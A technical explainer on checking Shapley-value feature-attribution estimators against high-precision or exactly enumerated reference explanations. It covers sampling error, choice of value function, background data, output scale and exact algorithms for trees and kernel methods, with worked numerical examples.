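# Validating feature-attribution methods against reference explanations computed with very large sample counts

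## What a reference explanation is and why one is computed

A feature attribution gives each input of a machine-learning model a score for its share of a single prediction. Suppose a model predicts from a census record that a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attribution might give education a large positive score, age a small negative one and marital status a score near zero. Developers use these scores to debug models, and lenders need something similar when the law requires them to tell an applicant why they refused credit. Tree ensembles and neural networks perform too many operations for anyone to read the scores off their parameters, so a separate procedure has to compute the scores, often by changing the model's inputs and recording how the output changes.

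That procedure is hard to check because no dataset lists the right attribution for each prediction of a real model, whereas anyone can test a classifier against labelled examples. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, points out that such a list would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning. That knowledge is what people wanted the explanation to provide.

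This problem has a partial solution. Many attribution methods estimate a number, the target quantity, that has an exact definition but takes too long to compute exactly. Random sampling can approximate it as closely as one likes, given enough computing time. Researchers therefore run a slow sampling method for far longer than an ordinary user would and treat the result, called the reference explanation, as ground truth. They then measure how far the results of a faster or newer method, called the candidate method, are from the reference explanation.

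(The word "reference" has other meanings in the literature. For Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, it is the baseline input against which a method compares the prediction. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) it is a run that uses the full training data to fill in missing features, and that run need not be an exact computation.)

### Coalitions and the Shapley value

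A common target quantity is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a rule for dividing a joint profit among people who contributed unequally. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. An employee's marginal contribution to a group is the extra profit the company makes when she joins it. This depends on who is already there, so Shapley's rule takes a weighted average of her marginal contributions over all the groups she might join.

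In a model, the features take the place of the employees. A coalition is a subset of features that keep their actual values while the others are treated as missing. The value function $v(S)$ gives the model's output when only the features in coalition $S$ are available. Few models accept missing values, so software usually replaces them with values from other rows of data, called the background set, and averages the resulting predictions. There are several defensible ways to replace missing values, and they lead to different Shapley values, but each makes $v$ an ordinary function from coalitions to numbers.

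For a model with a set $D$ of $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\Bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the marginal contribution of $i$ to the coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all $d!$ possible orders in which the members of $S$ come first, then $i$, then everything else, since there are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before $i$ and $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it. So the formula gives the average contribution of $i$ when the features are added one at a time, taken over every possible order.

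Shapley values use this average because no other rule has all four properties listed in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026). The scores sum to the difference between the full prediction and the output with no features (efficiency). Interchangeable features get equal scores (symmetry), and a feature that never changes the output gets zero (dummy). If one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs (linearity).

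A small example makes the rest easier to follow. Take three features A, B and C, with

$$v(\text{none})=0,\quad v(A)=0.2,\quad v(B)=0.1,\quad v(C)=0,$$
$$v(AB)=0.7,\quad v(AC)=0.2,\quad v(BC)=0.1,\quad v(ABC)=0.7.$$

A is worth 0.2 alone and B is worth 0.1, but together they are worth 0.7 because they reinforce each other. C adds nothing to any combination. The three features can arrive in six orders.

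| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

The exact Shapley values are therefore 0.4, 0.3 and 0. They sum to the full prediction of 0.7, and the surplus of 0.4 that A and B produce together is split equally between them.

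### Why exact computation runs out

To score a single feature, the formula compares each of the $2^{d-1}$ coalitions that lack it with the same coalition plus the feature. The same values of $v$ can be used for every feature, so the whole calculation needs one evaluation for each subset of $D$, or $2^d$ in total. That is eight evaluations for three features, 1,024 for ten, which a laptop can easily handle, and about a billion for 30. For the 79 features of NHANES, a set of American health-survey data that many of these papers use, it is about $6\times10^{23}$. Each evaluation may also be an average over the background set, in which case a hundred background rows multiply the number of model calls by a hundred.

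Some models, especially tree ensembles, have enough structure to allow a shortcut. When only a model's inputs and outputs are available, there is no general shortcut, so the practical approach is to evaluate a random sample of coalitions.

### Two ways to sample

Permutation sampling repeatedly draws a random order, adds the features one at a time in that order, and records what each one adds. A feature's estimated score is the average of its recorded contributions. One variant, which Chen and colleagues discuss as ApproShapley, uses each pass through an order to score every feature, which halves the number of evaluations and guarantees that the scores add up to the right total. Another method, IME, draws separate orders for each feature. It needs more evaluations per sample but allows extra samples for features whose contributions vary widely.

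In the example, A comes before B in half of all orders, so A contributes 0.2 or 0.6 with equal chance. Its contribution has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The average over $n$ independent orders has a typical random error, called the standard error, of $0.2/\sqrt{n}$. This is 0.02 with 100 orders and 0.002 with 10,000, so each further decimal place requires 100 times as many orders.

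The estimate for C is exact after a single order because C always adds zero. The contributions in each order sum to exactly 0.7, so B's error is equal and opposite to A's. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the split is right. The ranking can also be wrong. B ranks above A in about 17 per cent of runs with ten orders, and in fewer than 1 per cent with 100.

A problem with eight coalitions is small enough to compute exactly, without sampling. Sampling is useful when there are many features, because the standard error doesn't depend directly on the number of features. It depends only on how much a feature's contributions vary from order to order and on how many orders one draws, although the contributions can vary more in a bigger model. For the 79 health-survey features, 10,000 orders take about 780,000 coalition evaluations, which is slow but feasible.

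KernelSHAP reaches the same numbers by regression. Its inventors, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, considered an additive model of $v$: each feature has one score, and the predicted output for a coalition is $v(\text{none})$ plus the scores of its members. They showed that if one fits these scores by least squares over all coalitions, and gives each coalition the weight

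$$w(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

the fitted scores are exactly the Shapley values. Very small and very large coalitions weigh most. For the empty and the full coalition the weight is infinite, which in practice means that the fit must reproduce those two outputs exactly. KernelSHAP then saves work by drawing a random sample of coalitions, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and fitting the regression to the sample alone.

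With three features, the six intermediate coalitions all have the same weight, 1/3, and the best-fitting scores that sum to 0.7 are 0.4, 0.3 and 0, which are the Shapley values. The regression finds them even though its fit to $v$ is rather poor. It misses $v(A)$, $v(B)$, $v(AC)$ and $v(BC)$ by 0.2 each, because no sum of separate scores can reproduce the interaction between A and B.

### How a long run can replace the answer key

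An estimate can be wrong in two ways. Write $\phi$ for the vector of true Shapley values, $\hat\phi$ for the estimate and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over many repeated runs. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi-\mathbb{E}\hat\phi\|^2}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\|\mathbb{E}\hat\phi-\phi\|^2}_{\text{squared bias}}$$

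Variance measures how much repeated runs scatter around their average, and for a single score its square root is the standard error. Bias is the difference between that average and the true value, and averaging more runs does not remove it.

Agreement between repeated runs is a good sign only if the estimator converges to the correct values. Suppose a programming mistake made permutation sampling draw only orders that begin with A. Every run on the example would return 0.2, 0.5 and 0, so the variance would be zero, but the scores for A and B would both be off by 0.2.

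A consistent estimator gets arbitrarily close to the true value as the sample grows. Permutation sampling is consistent, and also unbiased at every sample size. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proved that KernelSHAP is consistent but could not prove that it is unbiased. They therefore measured its bias by explaining one prediction of a census-income model 250 times and splitting the error into bias and variance, as above. Nearly all of the error was variance.

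They needed the true values to measure error, so they used estimates computed with enough samples to ensure convergence, as they mention in a footnote. Such an estimate is a reference explanation. The value function and the Shapley formula together determine one vector of numbers, even when computing it exactly is infeasible. A consistent estimator converges to that vector as the number of samples grows, and the standard error indicates how far away the estimate probably still is. When that distance is small relative to the errors one wants to detect, the estimate can be used in place of the true values.

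How small the reference's error must be depends on the candidate method. In the example, if a fast method gives A a score of 0.43, it differs from the reference by about 0.03. When the reference uses 10,000 orders, its standard error is 0.002, so the difference is clearly due to the fast method. With only 100 orders, the standard error is 0.02, and the difference could easily come from the reference instead. Knowing that the reference estimator is consistent isn't enough to rule this out, because consistency describes what happens as the number of samples goes to infinity, and every actual run uses a finite number.

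*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) uses both exact and sampled references. For image classification with 16 patches per picture, it computes the reference values by enumerating all 65,536 coalitions. Another of its problems has 50 players, which are sources of training data rather than features, and exact computation would need about $10^{15}$ evaluations. The reference there comes from an independent sampling run of 4,000 evaluations per player, or 200,000 in all. Whether 200,000 is enough depends on how widely the contributions vary.

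### Two senses of "correct"

A "correct" attribution can mean one that accurately estimates a defined quantity, or one that explains well what the model does. A reference explanation provides direct evidence only about the accuracy of the estimate.

In the example, A's Shapley value is exactly 0.4, so a method that returns 0.4 is correct. But this value is an average, since A adds 0.2 when B is absent and 0.6 when B is present. Someone who wants to know what would happen without A learns little from the average, and the scores 0.4, 0.3 and 0 don't show the interaction between A and B. More samples would not help with either question, because the scores are already exact.

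Papers on estimators report accuracy in the narrow sense. For example, *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) tests its methods on eight datasets and scores them by relative squared error against the true values. These scores don't measure whether Shapley values are useful to anybody, and shouldn't be expected to. On the wider sense, Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods with different assumptions disagree, asking which is correct is usually an ill-posed question, because an attribution has meaning only relative to the assumptions that define it. That may be too strong for a user with a definite purpose, who can at least ask which definition serves it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) addresses a question of that kind. It treats Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each choice of background data, and audits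 whether the usual evaluation scores correspond to usefulness to people.

Keeping the senses apart helps diagnose strange heatmaps. Dembinsky and colleagues describe someone who sees one and cannot tell whether the explanation method or the model has failed. If the candidate's scores closely match a precise reference, estimation error is not the cause, and the strangeness comes from the model or from the definition of the scores.

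### Other yardsticks

Comparing an explanation method with a trusted one is a recognised type of evaluation. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics in 362 publications into 41 groups, and one group, mutual coherence, covers such comparisons and has 19 sources. They classify it mainly under plausibility and only partly under fidelity to the model, and they repeat a warning from Kumar and co-authors that checking one explanation method against another may only reproduce the biases they share. The warning is fair when the two methods have different targets, or when agreement is taken as evidence that the explanation is good in a wider sense. It applies less when the candidate and reference estimate the same quantity from the same value function, because the shared assumptions are then deliberate and cancel out, leaving only the computational error.

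Human annotation is far more common, with 69 sources in the same review. People mark the words or image regions that they think justify a label, and the score measures how well the attribution overlaps with the marks. But the marks describe human reasons, which may differ from the model's. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate attribution highlights the water and scores badly against annotators who drew boxes around the boats. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning), and argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) applied automatic metrics meant for machine-made rationales to human rationales from six language datasets, and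 concluded that both the rationales and the metrics can fail to work as intended.

Deletion tests, with 75 sources, don't rely on human opinion. The tester removes features from the input, starting with the highest score, and tracks the prediction; the faster it falls, the better the attribution. The test measures the model's behaviour directly, needs no reference, and can compare methods that have nothing in common. However, the altered inputs may look unlike anything in the training data. The test is also a rough check on the scores, because its usual form uses only their order. In the three-feature example, the exact values are 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0 for C, so the tester deletes A first and then B, and the prediction falls from 0.7 to 0.1 to 0. A permutation sampler that stopped after the single order B, A, C would give 0.6, 0.1 and 0. Its scores for A and B are each wrong by 0.2,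 but the deletion test gives the same result.

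## Fixing the quantity to be estimated

The three-feature example gave all eight values of $v$, so the Shapley values could be calculated directly. A real model doesn't come with these values. Whoever explains a prediction must first decide which output to explain, what counts as one feature, and how to treat features outside a coalition. Until then, a sampler has no true attribution to converge to. Two people who make different decisions will still get different attributions after unlimited sampling, though neither has made a mistake.

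### Ways to remove a feature

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input to explain, $x_S$ its values on the features in coalition $S$, and $\bar S$ the features outside $S$. The simplest rule copies the missing values from one fixed input $b$, the baseline:

$$v_{\text{base}}(S)=f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S})$$

Sarpong and Commey list an all-zero input, the population mean and, for images, a blurred picture among the common choices. The usual method of filling gaps from background rows approximates the marginal rule, which averages over a randomly drawn input $X$:

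$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The draw ignores $x_S$, so it can combine one applicant's age of 20 with another's 30 years of employment. The conditional rule avoids this by averaging only over inputs that share the known values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

The rules can disagree even on a trivial model. One such model takes two features, each 0 or 1, and returns the first, $f(x)=x_1$. In the data, each feature is 1 half the time, and the two agree in 90 per cent of rows. The input to explain is (1, 1).

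| Rule | $v$(none) | $v(1)$ | $v(2)$ | $v(1,2)$ | Score of input 1 | Score of input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

All six scores are exact. The conditional rule gives 0.2 to an input that the model never uses, because that input predicts the one the model uses. Sarpong and Commey note that the marginal and conditional rules agree only when the features are independent. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes marginal values as explaining what the model does with its inputs, and conditional values as explaining the prediction as a random quantity.

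A fourth rule trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the model's output from inputs with randomly chosen features masked, and uses the surrogate's output as $v(S)$. With a squared-error loss, the best possible surrogate returns the conditional expectation. An actual surrogate only approximates it, so its errors become part of the target quantity, and anyone who wants to reproduce the reference needs its weights as well as the model's. (The developers of FastSHAP, a network that outputs attributions in one pass, tested it under three value functions.)

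A method's name doesn't tell the reader which rule it follows. Kotsiopoulos and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP starts from the conditional expectation but then assumes independent features, which turns it into the marginal expectation. TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for tree ensembles, has two versions. The interventional version computes marginal values for a given background set. The path-dependent version is meant to compute conditional values, but it computes the Shapley values of a third game, which depends on the internal structure of the trees. Two ensembles that make identical predictions can therefore get different scores from it.

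### Output scale, feature groups and checkpoint

A classifier's output can be expressed as a probability $p$ or as log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Sarpong and Commey take $f$ to be the logit, the score before a network converts it into a probability, whereas *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* uses probabilities. The choice can reverse a ranking of features, because Shapley values average differences in $f$ and the conversion from log-odds to probability is nonlinear.

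With three features, A's score minus B's score is the average of $v(A)-v(B)$ and $v(AC)-v(BC)$. Suppose a model's log-odds are 1 for A, 0 for B, 4 for AC and 6 for BC. The two differences are 1 and −2, so B scores 0.5 higher than A. Converted to probabilities, the same outputs are 0.731, 0.500, 0.982 and 0.998. The differences become 0.231 and −0.016, so A scores about 0.11 higher than B.

With a background set, the result also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the conversion to log-odds. If two background rows give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99, the average of their log-odds is 2.30, but the log-odds of their average probability is 1.07.

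The analyst also chooses what counts as a feature. Occupation may enter a model as a dozen 0/1 columns, which can be scored separately or as one feature. A group's score is generally not the sum of its members' scores. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 only when three columns are all present. Scored separately, each column gets 1/3. If two of them are combined into one feature, that feature and the remaining column each get 1/2, so the pair's share falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Kotsiopoulos and colleagues mention that people often group features that depend on one another, and that other rules, such as the Owen value, divide credit both among groups and within them. Each of these choices defines a different quantity to estimate.

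Finally, $f$ must refer to one particular set of trained weights. Retraining the same network from another random seed can produce a model that is just as accurate but depends on its inputs differently, so a reference computed for one model is not valid for the other. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, some neural-network runs had different model outputs from the reference runs they were compared with, so the team could not say that the background rows alone caused the gap in scores. Such mismatches are easy to miss, but comparing $f(x)$ before comparing any scores would catch this one.

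### Nested sampling

Suppose all these choices are in place and the rule is the marginal one. A long permutation run then contains two loops. The outer loop draws feature orders, and so decides which coalitions to evaluate. The inner loop computes $v(S)$ for each coalition by averaging over $m$ background rows $z^{(1)},\dots,z^{(m)}$:

$$\hat v(S)=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m} f\bigl(x_S,\,z^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

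People usually draw the background rows once and reuse them. Sampling more orders then brings the estimate closer to the Shapley values of $\hat v$, which differ from those of $v_{\text{marg}}$.

In the three-feature example, C does nothing, so $v(AB)$ and $v(ABC)$ both equal the model's actual prediction whatever background rows are chosen. Suppose the chosen rows make the other six values 0.05 too low. Because the example sets $v(\text{none})=0$ and measures the other values from there, $v(AB)$ and $v(ABC)$ appear 0.05 too high and the rest appear correct. A's contribution is then 0.05 too high in the half of the orders where B comes before A, and correct in the other half, so its score is 0.025 too high. B's score is too high by the same amount. Drawing more orders doesn't remove this error, and the run converges to 0.425, 0.325 and 0. These scores still pass the check on their sum, because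 they add up to 0.75, the difference between the prediction and the faulty $v(\text{none})$.

The size of the error follows from linearity. Since $\hat v$ is the average of $m$ baseline value functions, one per row, its Shapley values are the average of $m$ sets of baseline Shapley values. For $n$ orders and $m$ independently drawn rows, the expected squared error in the score of feature $i$ is therefore roughly

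$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2\bigr]\approx\frac{\tau_i^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_i^2}{m}$$

where $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of the feature's contribution from order to order, and $\sigma_i$ that of its baseline Shapley value from row to row. If both are 0.2, then 10,000 orders and 100 rows leave a typical error of 0.0201. A million orders would reduce it to 0.0200.

One remedy is to draw a new background row with each new order. Kotsiopoulos and colleagues compare this kind of joint sampling with sampling $K$ coalitions and averaging each over $K$ rows, which takes on the order of $K^2$ model calls and leaves an error of order $1/\sqrt K$. Drawing one coalition and one row together, $K$ times, leaves an error of the same order with only about $K$ calls. They credit joint sampling to Štrumbelj and Kononenko and extend it, with convergence proofs, to other game values and to grouped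 features.

The other remedy is to make the background set part of the definition. The target is then the Shapley value for those particular rows, and the second term in the formula disappears. Kotsiopoulos and colleagues call this the empirical marginal game, and give adjusted algorithms that converge to it instead of to the population value. Fixing the background set is usually the cleaner option for testing a candidate method, provided the candidate uses the same rows. A candidate with its own 100 rows has a different target, so it would appear to have an error even if it estimated that target perfectly.

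### How much errors in $v$ matter

*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) introduces Leverage SHAP, a variant of KernelSHAP that gives all coalition sizes an equal share of the sample, and tests how errors in $v$ affect the scores. The experiment added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation between 0.0005 and 1 to the values of $v$, and allowed each estimator ten evaluations per feature. Musco and Witter could compute exact values for comparison because the models were tree ensembles. At noise levels up to 0.1, Leverage SHAP was the most accurate estimator on every dataset where the budget didn't cover all coalitions. At 0.5 and above, the noise dominated, and the optimised KernelSHAP from the standard SHAP software was about as accurate as Leverage SHAP, and slightly more accurate in some cases.

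The exception was IRIS, a dataset with four features. Forty evaluations are more than enough to cover its 16 coalitions, and without noise both methods recovered the Shapley values almost perfectly. With noise, the error came entirely from the noise. If the 16 coalition values have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, each Shapley value computed from them has an error with standard deviation of about $0.58\sigma$, and choosing coalitions differently cannot reduce it.

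The added noise is independent from one coalition to the next, whereas a fixed background set causes related errors in many coalitions at once. Some of this shared error cancels when one value of $v$ is subtracted from another, as it did for A's contribution in the orders where A comes before B. Unlike independent noise, the remaining error does not average out over more coalitions.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* measures the effect in runs of ordinary size. It names three entangled reasons why repeated SHAP runs differ: coalition sampling, the background rows, and model training. It reruns the pipeline with separate seeds for the model and the background, using 100 background rows each time. Neither seed reliably controls the coalition sampling, so the design separates only background effects from model effects. The paper therefore does not attribute all the variation found with a fixed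 model to the background.

This caution seems hardly necessary for most of the datasets. The KernelSHAP runs had a budget of up to 1,024 coalitions, enough to cover every coalition for the three datasets with eight or ten features. Only German Credit, with 16 features, needed sampling. On the other three, differences between KernelSHAP runs on the same model should come almost entirely from the background data.

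Those differences were large on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers. With a transformer model, two random backgrounds gave different top-ranked features in 42.9 per cent of comparisons. CTE, which selects rows that together resemble the full data, reduced this only to 32.0 per cent. On this dataset and the similarly large ACS Income, redrawing the background changed the explanations more than retraining the model did. On German Credit and Diabetes, which have fewer than 1,000 rows each, retraining generally changed them more.

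The team also tried K-Means, which replaces the training data with weighted cluster centres. Repeated runs gave nearly identical scores, but on Give Me Some Credit the K-Means scores were on average 0.026 to 0.051 away from those of a run with the full training data, roughly three to eight times as far as the scores from random rows. The runs agreed with one another because they all estimated the value function defined by the cluster centres, which differs from the one defined by the full training data.

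### Two Shapley estimators that disagreed

Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, ranked the columns of relational databases, which consist of several linked tables, by their importance to a neural network. To remove a column they overwrite it with a constant: the mean for numbers, dates and text embeddings, and the most frequent value for categories. Their $v(S)$ is the average absolute change in the prediction, over a set $T$ of evaluated rows, when only the columns in $S$ keep their values:

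$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\bigl|f(t)-f_S(t)\bigr|$$

Here $f_S(t)$ is the prediction for row $t$ after the overwriting. For a linear model, ordinary baseline Shapley values are trivial to compute, since each is a coefficient times the feature's distance from the baseline. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues prove that with the absolute value in $v$, exact computation is #P-hard even for a linear model, so no efficient algorithm for it is known.

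They therefore estimated the Shapley values twice, once with permutation sampling and once with KernelSHAP. They ran permutation sampling until a plot of the hourly changes in the scores flattened. They gave KernelSHAP a fixed budget of 3,000 coalitions, and its curves flattened too. The two methods mostly agreed on the top columns, but on some tasks they ranked the lower columns differently. The tasks they name (two about clinical trials and one about attendance at social events) all come from the two databases with the most columns, 140 and 128. They attributed the differences to the methods' "distinct estimation mechanisms", since both methods appeared to have converged.

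This explanation is hard to accept because both runs use the same model, columns, constants and $v$. They therefore have the same target quantity, and every consistent estimator converges to it. Either at least one run had not yet converged, which is possible even if its curve was flattening, or at least one was converging to something other than the Shapley values.

The printed KernelSHAP formula suggests how the second could have happened. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues include all the smallest and largest coalitions and draw the rest with probability proportional to the kernel weight. The regression then multiplies each squared error by that same weight, so the weight counts twice for the sampled coalitions. The standard version, which Musco and Witter set out, also divides each sampled coalition's squared error by the probability of drawing it. The weight and the probability then cancel,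 and all sampled coalitions count equally.

With 140 columns, a sampled two-column coalition would then count 138 times less than a one-column coalition, and a three-column coalition about 9,450 times less. Coalitions with exactly one column present or exactly one missing should carry about 18 per cent of the total weight. Under the printed formula and a budget of 3,000, they would carry at least 93 per cent. The scores would mostly reflect what each column does on its own or when it alone is missing. (The formula also omits the constraint on the sum of the scores. With correct weights and all coalitions included, this would shift every score equally and leave the ranking alone.)

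This remains a conjecture, since the code may handle the weights properly even though the formula does not. A small test could settle it. Holding all but ten columns at their actual values leaves only 1,024 coalitions, few enough to compute the exact Shapley values and see which estimator approaches them.

### Why conditional values need a known distribution

Under the baseline and marginal rules, anyone with the model and some data can compute $v(S)$ by calling the model. The conditional rule also requires the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, which the model does not provide. Looking up matching rows rarely works because, with several continuous features, a dataset seldom has a row that matches $x_S$ exactly. The distribution therefore has to be estimated, and the errors in that estimate behave like those of a fixed background set.

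In the two-input example, suppose someone estimates that the inputs agree in 80 per cent of rows instead of 90. Then $v(2)$ is 0.8, and the scores are 0.35 and 0.15 instead of 0.3 and 0.2. Both are off by 0.05 even though the calculation uses all four coalitions. So on real data, a long run gives precise Shapley values for the fitted distribution, but their distance from the true conditional values remains unknown.

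Researchers get around this by generating the data themselves. If the features follow a multivariate normal distribution with known mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the missing features given $x_S$ are normal too, with mean

$$\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S-\mu_S)$$

and a covariance that $\Sigma$ also determines. One can draw from this distribution as often as necessary, so $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ is available to any desired precision, and a reference explanation becomes possible again.

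In *A comparative study of methods for estimating model-agnostic Shapley value explanations*, Olsen and co-authors use simulations to measure how precisely several classes of method estimate the conditional expectations, and thereby the conditional Shapley values. Some methods draw the missing features from an estimated distribution and average the model's output, while others fit a regression that predicts the output from the known features. Parametric methods, which assume a particular family of distributions, were generally the most accurate when that assumption was almost correct. When the distribution is unknown, Olsen and co-authors recommend a generative model or a regression similar in form to the model being explained.

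The parametric methods do well in this kind of test partly because the simulated data match their assumptions, as when a method that assumes normality is tested on normal data. A ranking from simulated data is therefore evidence about real data only to the extent that the real features depend on one another in a similar way to the simulated ones.

### What a reference must declare

Reference scores are reusable only if other people can recompute $v(S)$ for any coalition. For that they need:

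- the trained weights and the preprocessing code, together with $f(x)$ for each explained input, so that they can check they have loaded the same model;
- the output being explained, including the class, the scale, and whether the averaging over background rows comes before or after any conversion to log-odds;
- the list of features and groups, and any inputs that never change (Levi-Yosefi and colleagues, for instance, leave the keys that link the tables untouched);
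- the removal rule, with the baseline values, the surrogate's weights or the assumed distribution, depending on the rule;
- the background rows themselves, with their weights if they are cluster centres, and a statement of whether they define the target quantity or stand in for a larger population;
- the attribution rule, such as the Shapley value or the Owen value, and for a regression estimator the weights and constraints it actually applies;
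- separate random seeds for training the model, drawing the background and sampling the coalitions.

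## Choosing exact computation or heavy sampling

Once the target quantity is fixed, the best reference explanation has no sampling error. Enumeration achieves this when there are few features, and exact algorithms for some kinds of model can handle many more. Heavy sampling is for the remaining cases, mainly neural networks with more than about 25 features.

### Enumerating every coalition

Enumerating all $2^d$ coalitions of $d$ features leaves only rounding error in the scores. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) test the estimator ProxySHAP on 54 datasets and enumerate all coalitions for problems with up to 25 features. At 25 features, each prediction requires 33.6 million coalitions.

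For small problems, enumerating every coalition takes fewer model evaluations than a long sampling run. Permutation sampling with 10,000 orders takes $10{,}000\times(d-1)$ evaluations, since all orders share the empty and the full coalition. With 17 features, that is 160,000 evaluations, more than the 131,072 coalitions that exist. Covert and Lee used sampling to compute their reference values for a census-income prediction, but they may well have been able to use enumeration. In the benchmark that *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) uses, the Adult census dataset has 14 features and therefore only 16,384 coalitions.

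Researchers can also merge features until enumeration becomes feasible. Fumagalli and colleagues divide images into 9, 14 or 16 regions and cut film reviews to 14 words. This gives exact values for the merged features, but merging changes the target quantity and makes the problem easier. A good result with 16 large patches is therefore weak evidence of how well an attribution method would perform on the same image model with 196 small ones.

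### Exact algorithms for special models

Decision trees allow an exact calculation because each leaf depends on only a few features. Take one input and one background row. A coalition leads to a given leaf only if it contains every feature in some set $R$ and none in another set $L$. If the leaf's output is $c$, and the sets have $r$ and $\ell$ members, the leaf contributes

$$+\,c\,\frac{(r-1)!\,\ell!}{(r+\ell)!}\ \text{ to each feature in } R,\qquad -\,c\,\frac{r!\,(\ell-1)!}{(r+\ell)!}\ \text{ to each feature in } L.$$

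The first fraction is the share of orders in which the feature arrives after the rest of $R$ and before all of $L$.

The three-feature example corresponds to a tree that splits on A and then on B. The leaf for A without B outputs 0.2, which contributes 0.1 to A and −0.1 to B. The leaf for B without A outputs 0.1, which contributes −0.05 to A and 0.05 to B. The leaf for both outputs 0.7, which contributes 0.35 to each. The totals are 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B, as before. For a whole ensemble and background set, one sums the results over trees and averages them over rows. Thies and colleagues extend this kind of calculation to interactions between features and use it to get reference values for tree models too large to enumerate.

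A TreeSHAP reference must use the same value function as the estimators being tested. Fumagalli and colleagues take their tabular reference values from path-dependent TreeSHAP, which is fair because their estimators also use the path-dependent value function. But Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, note that TreeSHAP usually gives different results from permutation sampling and KernelSHAP, which typically use the marginal value function. A marginal sampler compared with path-dependent TreeSHAP would show an error that more samples could not remove.

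Some kernel methods also have an exact algorithm. These models predict by comparing the input with each training row, and a product kernel computes the similarity as a product of one factor per feature. Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, remove a feature by setting its factor to 1. All coalitions of the same size have the same Shapley weight, so their algorithm, PKeX-Shapley, needs only the sum of the products for each size. It builds these sums one feature at a time, as when multiplying out a polynomial. Its running time grows with the square of the number of features. In their timing test, brute force was limited to 20 features in 20 seconds, while PKeX-Shapley scaled to 1,000.

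PKeX-Shapley values are exact only for the method's own removal rule, which sets the missing feature's kernel factor to 1 for every training row. With the common Gaussian kernel, a factor of 1 means that the input and the training row have the same value for that feature. The rule therefore describes an input that matches every row on the missing feature, which is impossible unless the rows all share one value. For this reason, PKeX-Shapley values cannot serve as a reference for a candidate method that uses the marginal rule.

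Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, cover more models and do allow a fixed background set. Their starting point is a value function that multiplies one number $u_j$ for each feature present. Suppose each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. When feature $i$ arrives at time $t$, each other feature is already there with probability $t$, so its factor averages $1-t+tu_j$. This gives

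$$\phi_i=(u_i-1)\int_0^1\prod_{j\neq i}(1-t+tu_j)\,dt.$$

For example, with two features and factors of 2 and 3, the first feature's score is $\int_0^1(1+2t)\,dt=2$. The integrand is a polynomial, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard numerical method, integrates it exactly from its values at $\lceil d/2\rceil$ points. Tree ensembles, product kernels, Cox survival models and logistic regression on the odds scale can all be written as sums of such products.

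On a survival model with 396,065 features, the exact calculation took about five minutes of GPU time per explanation. Allowing an error of $10^{-6}$ in each score reduced the time to 0.36 seconds. This limit doesn't include rounding error or the difference between a finite background set and the population it represents.

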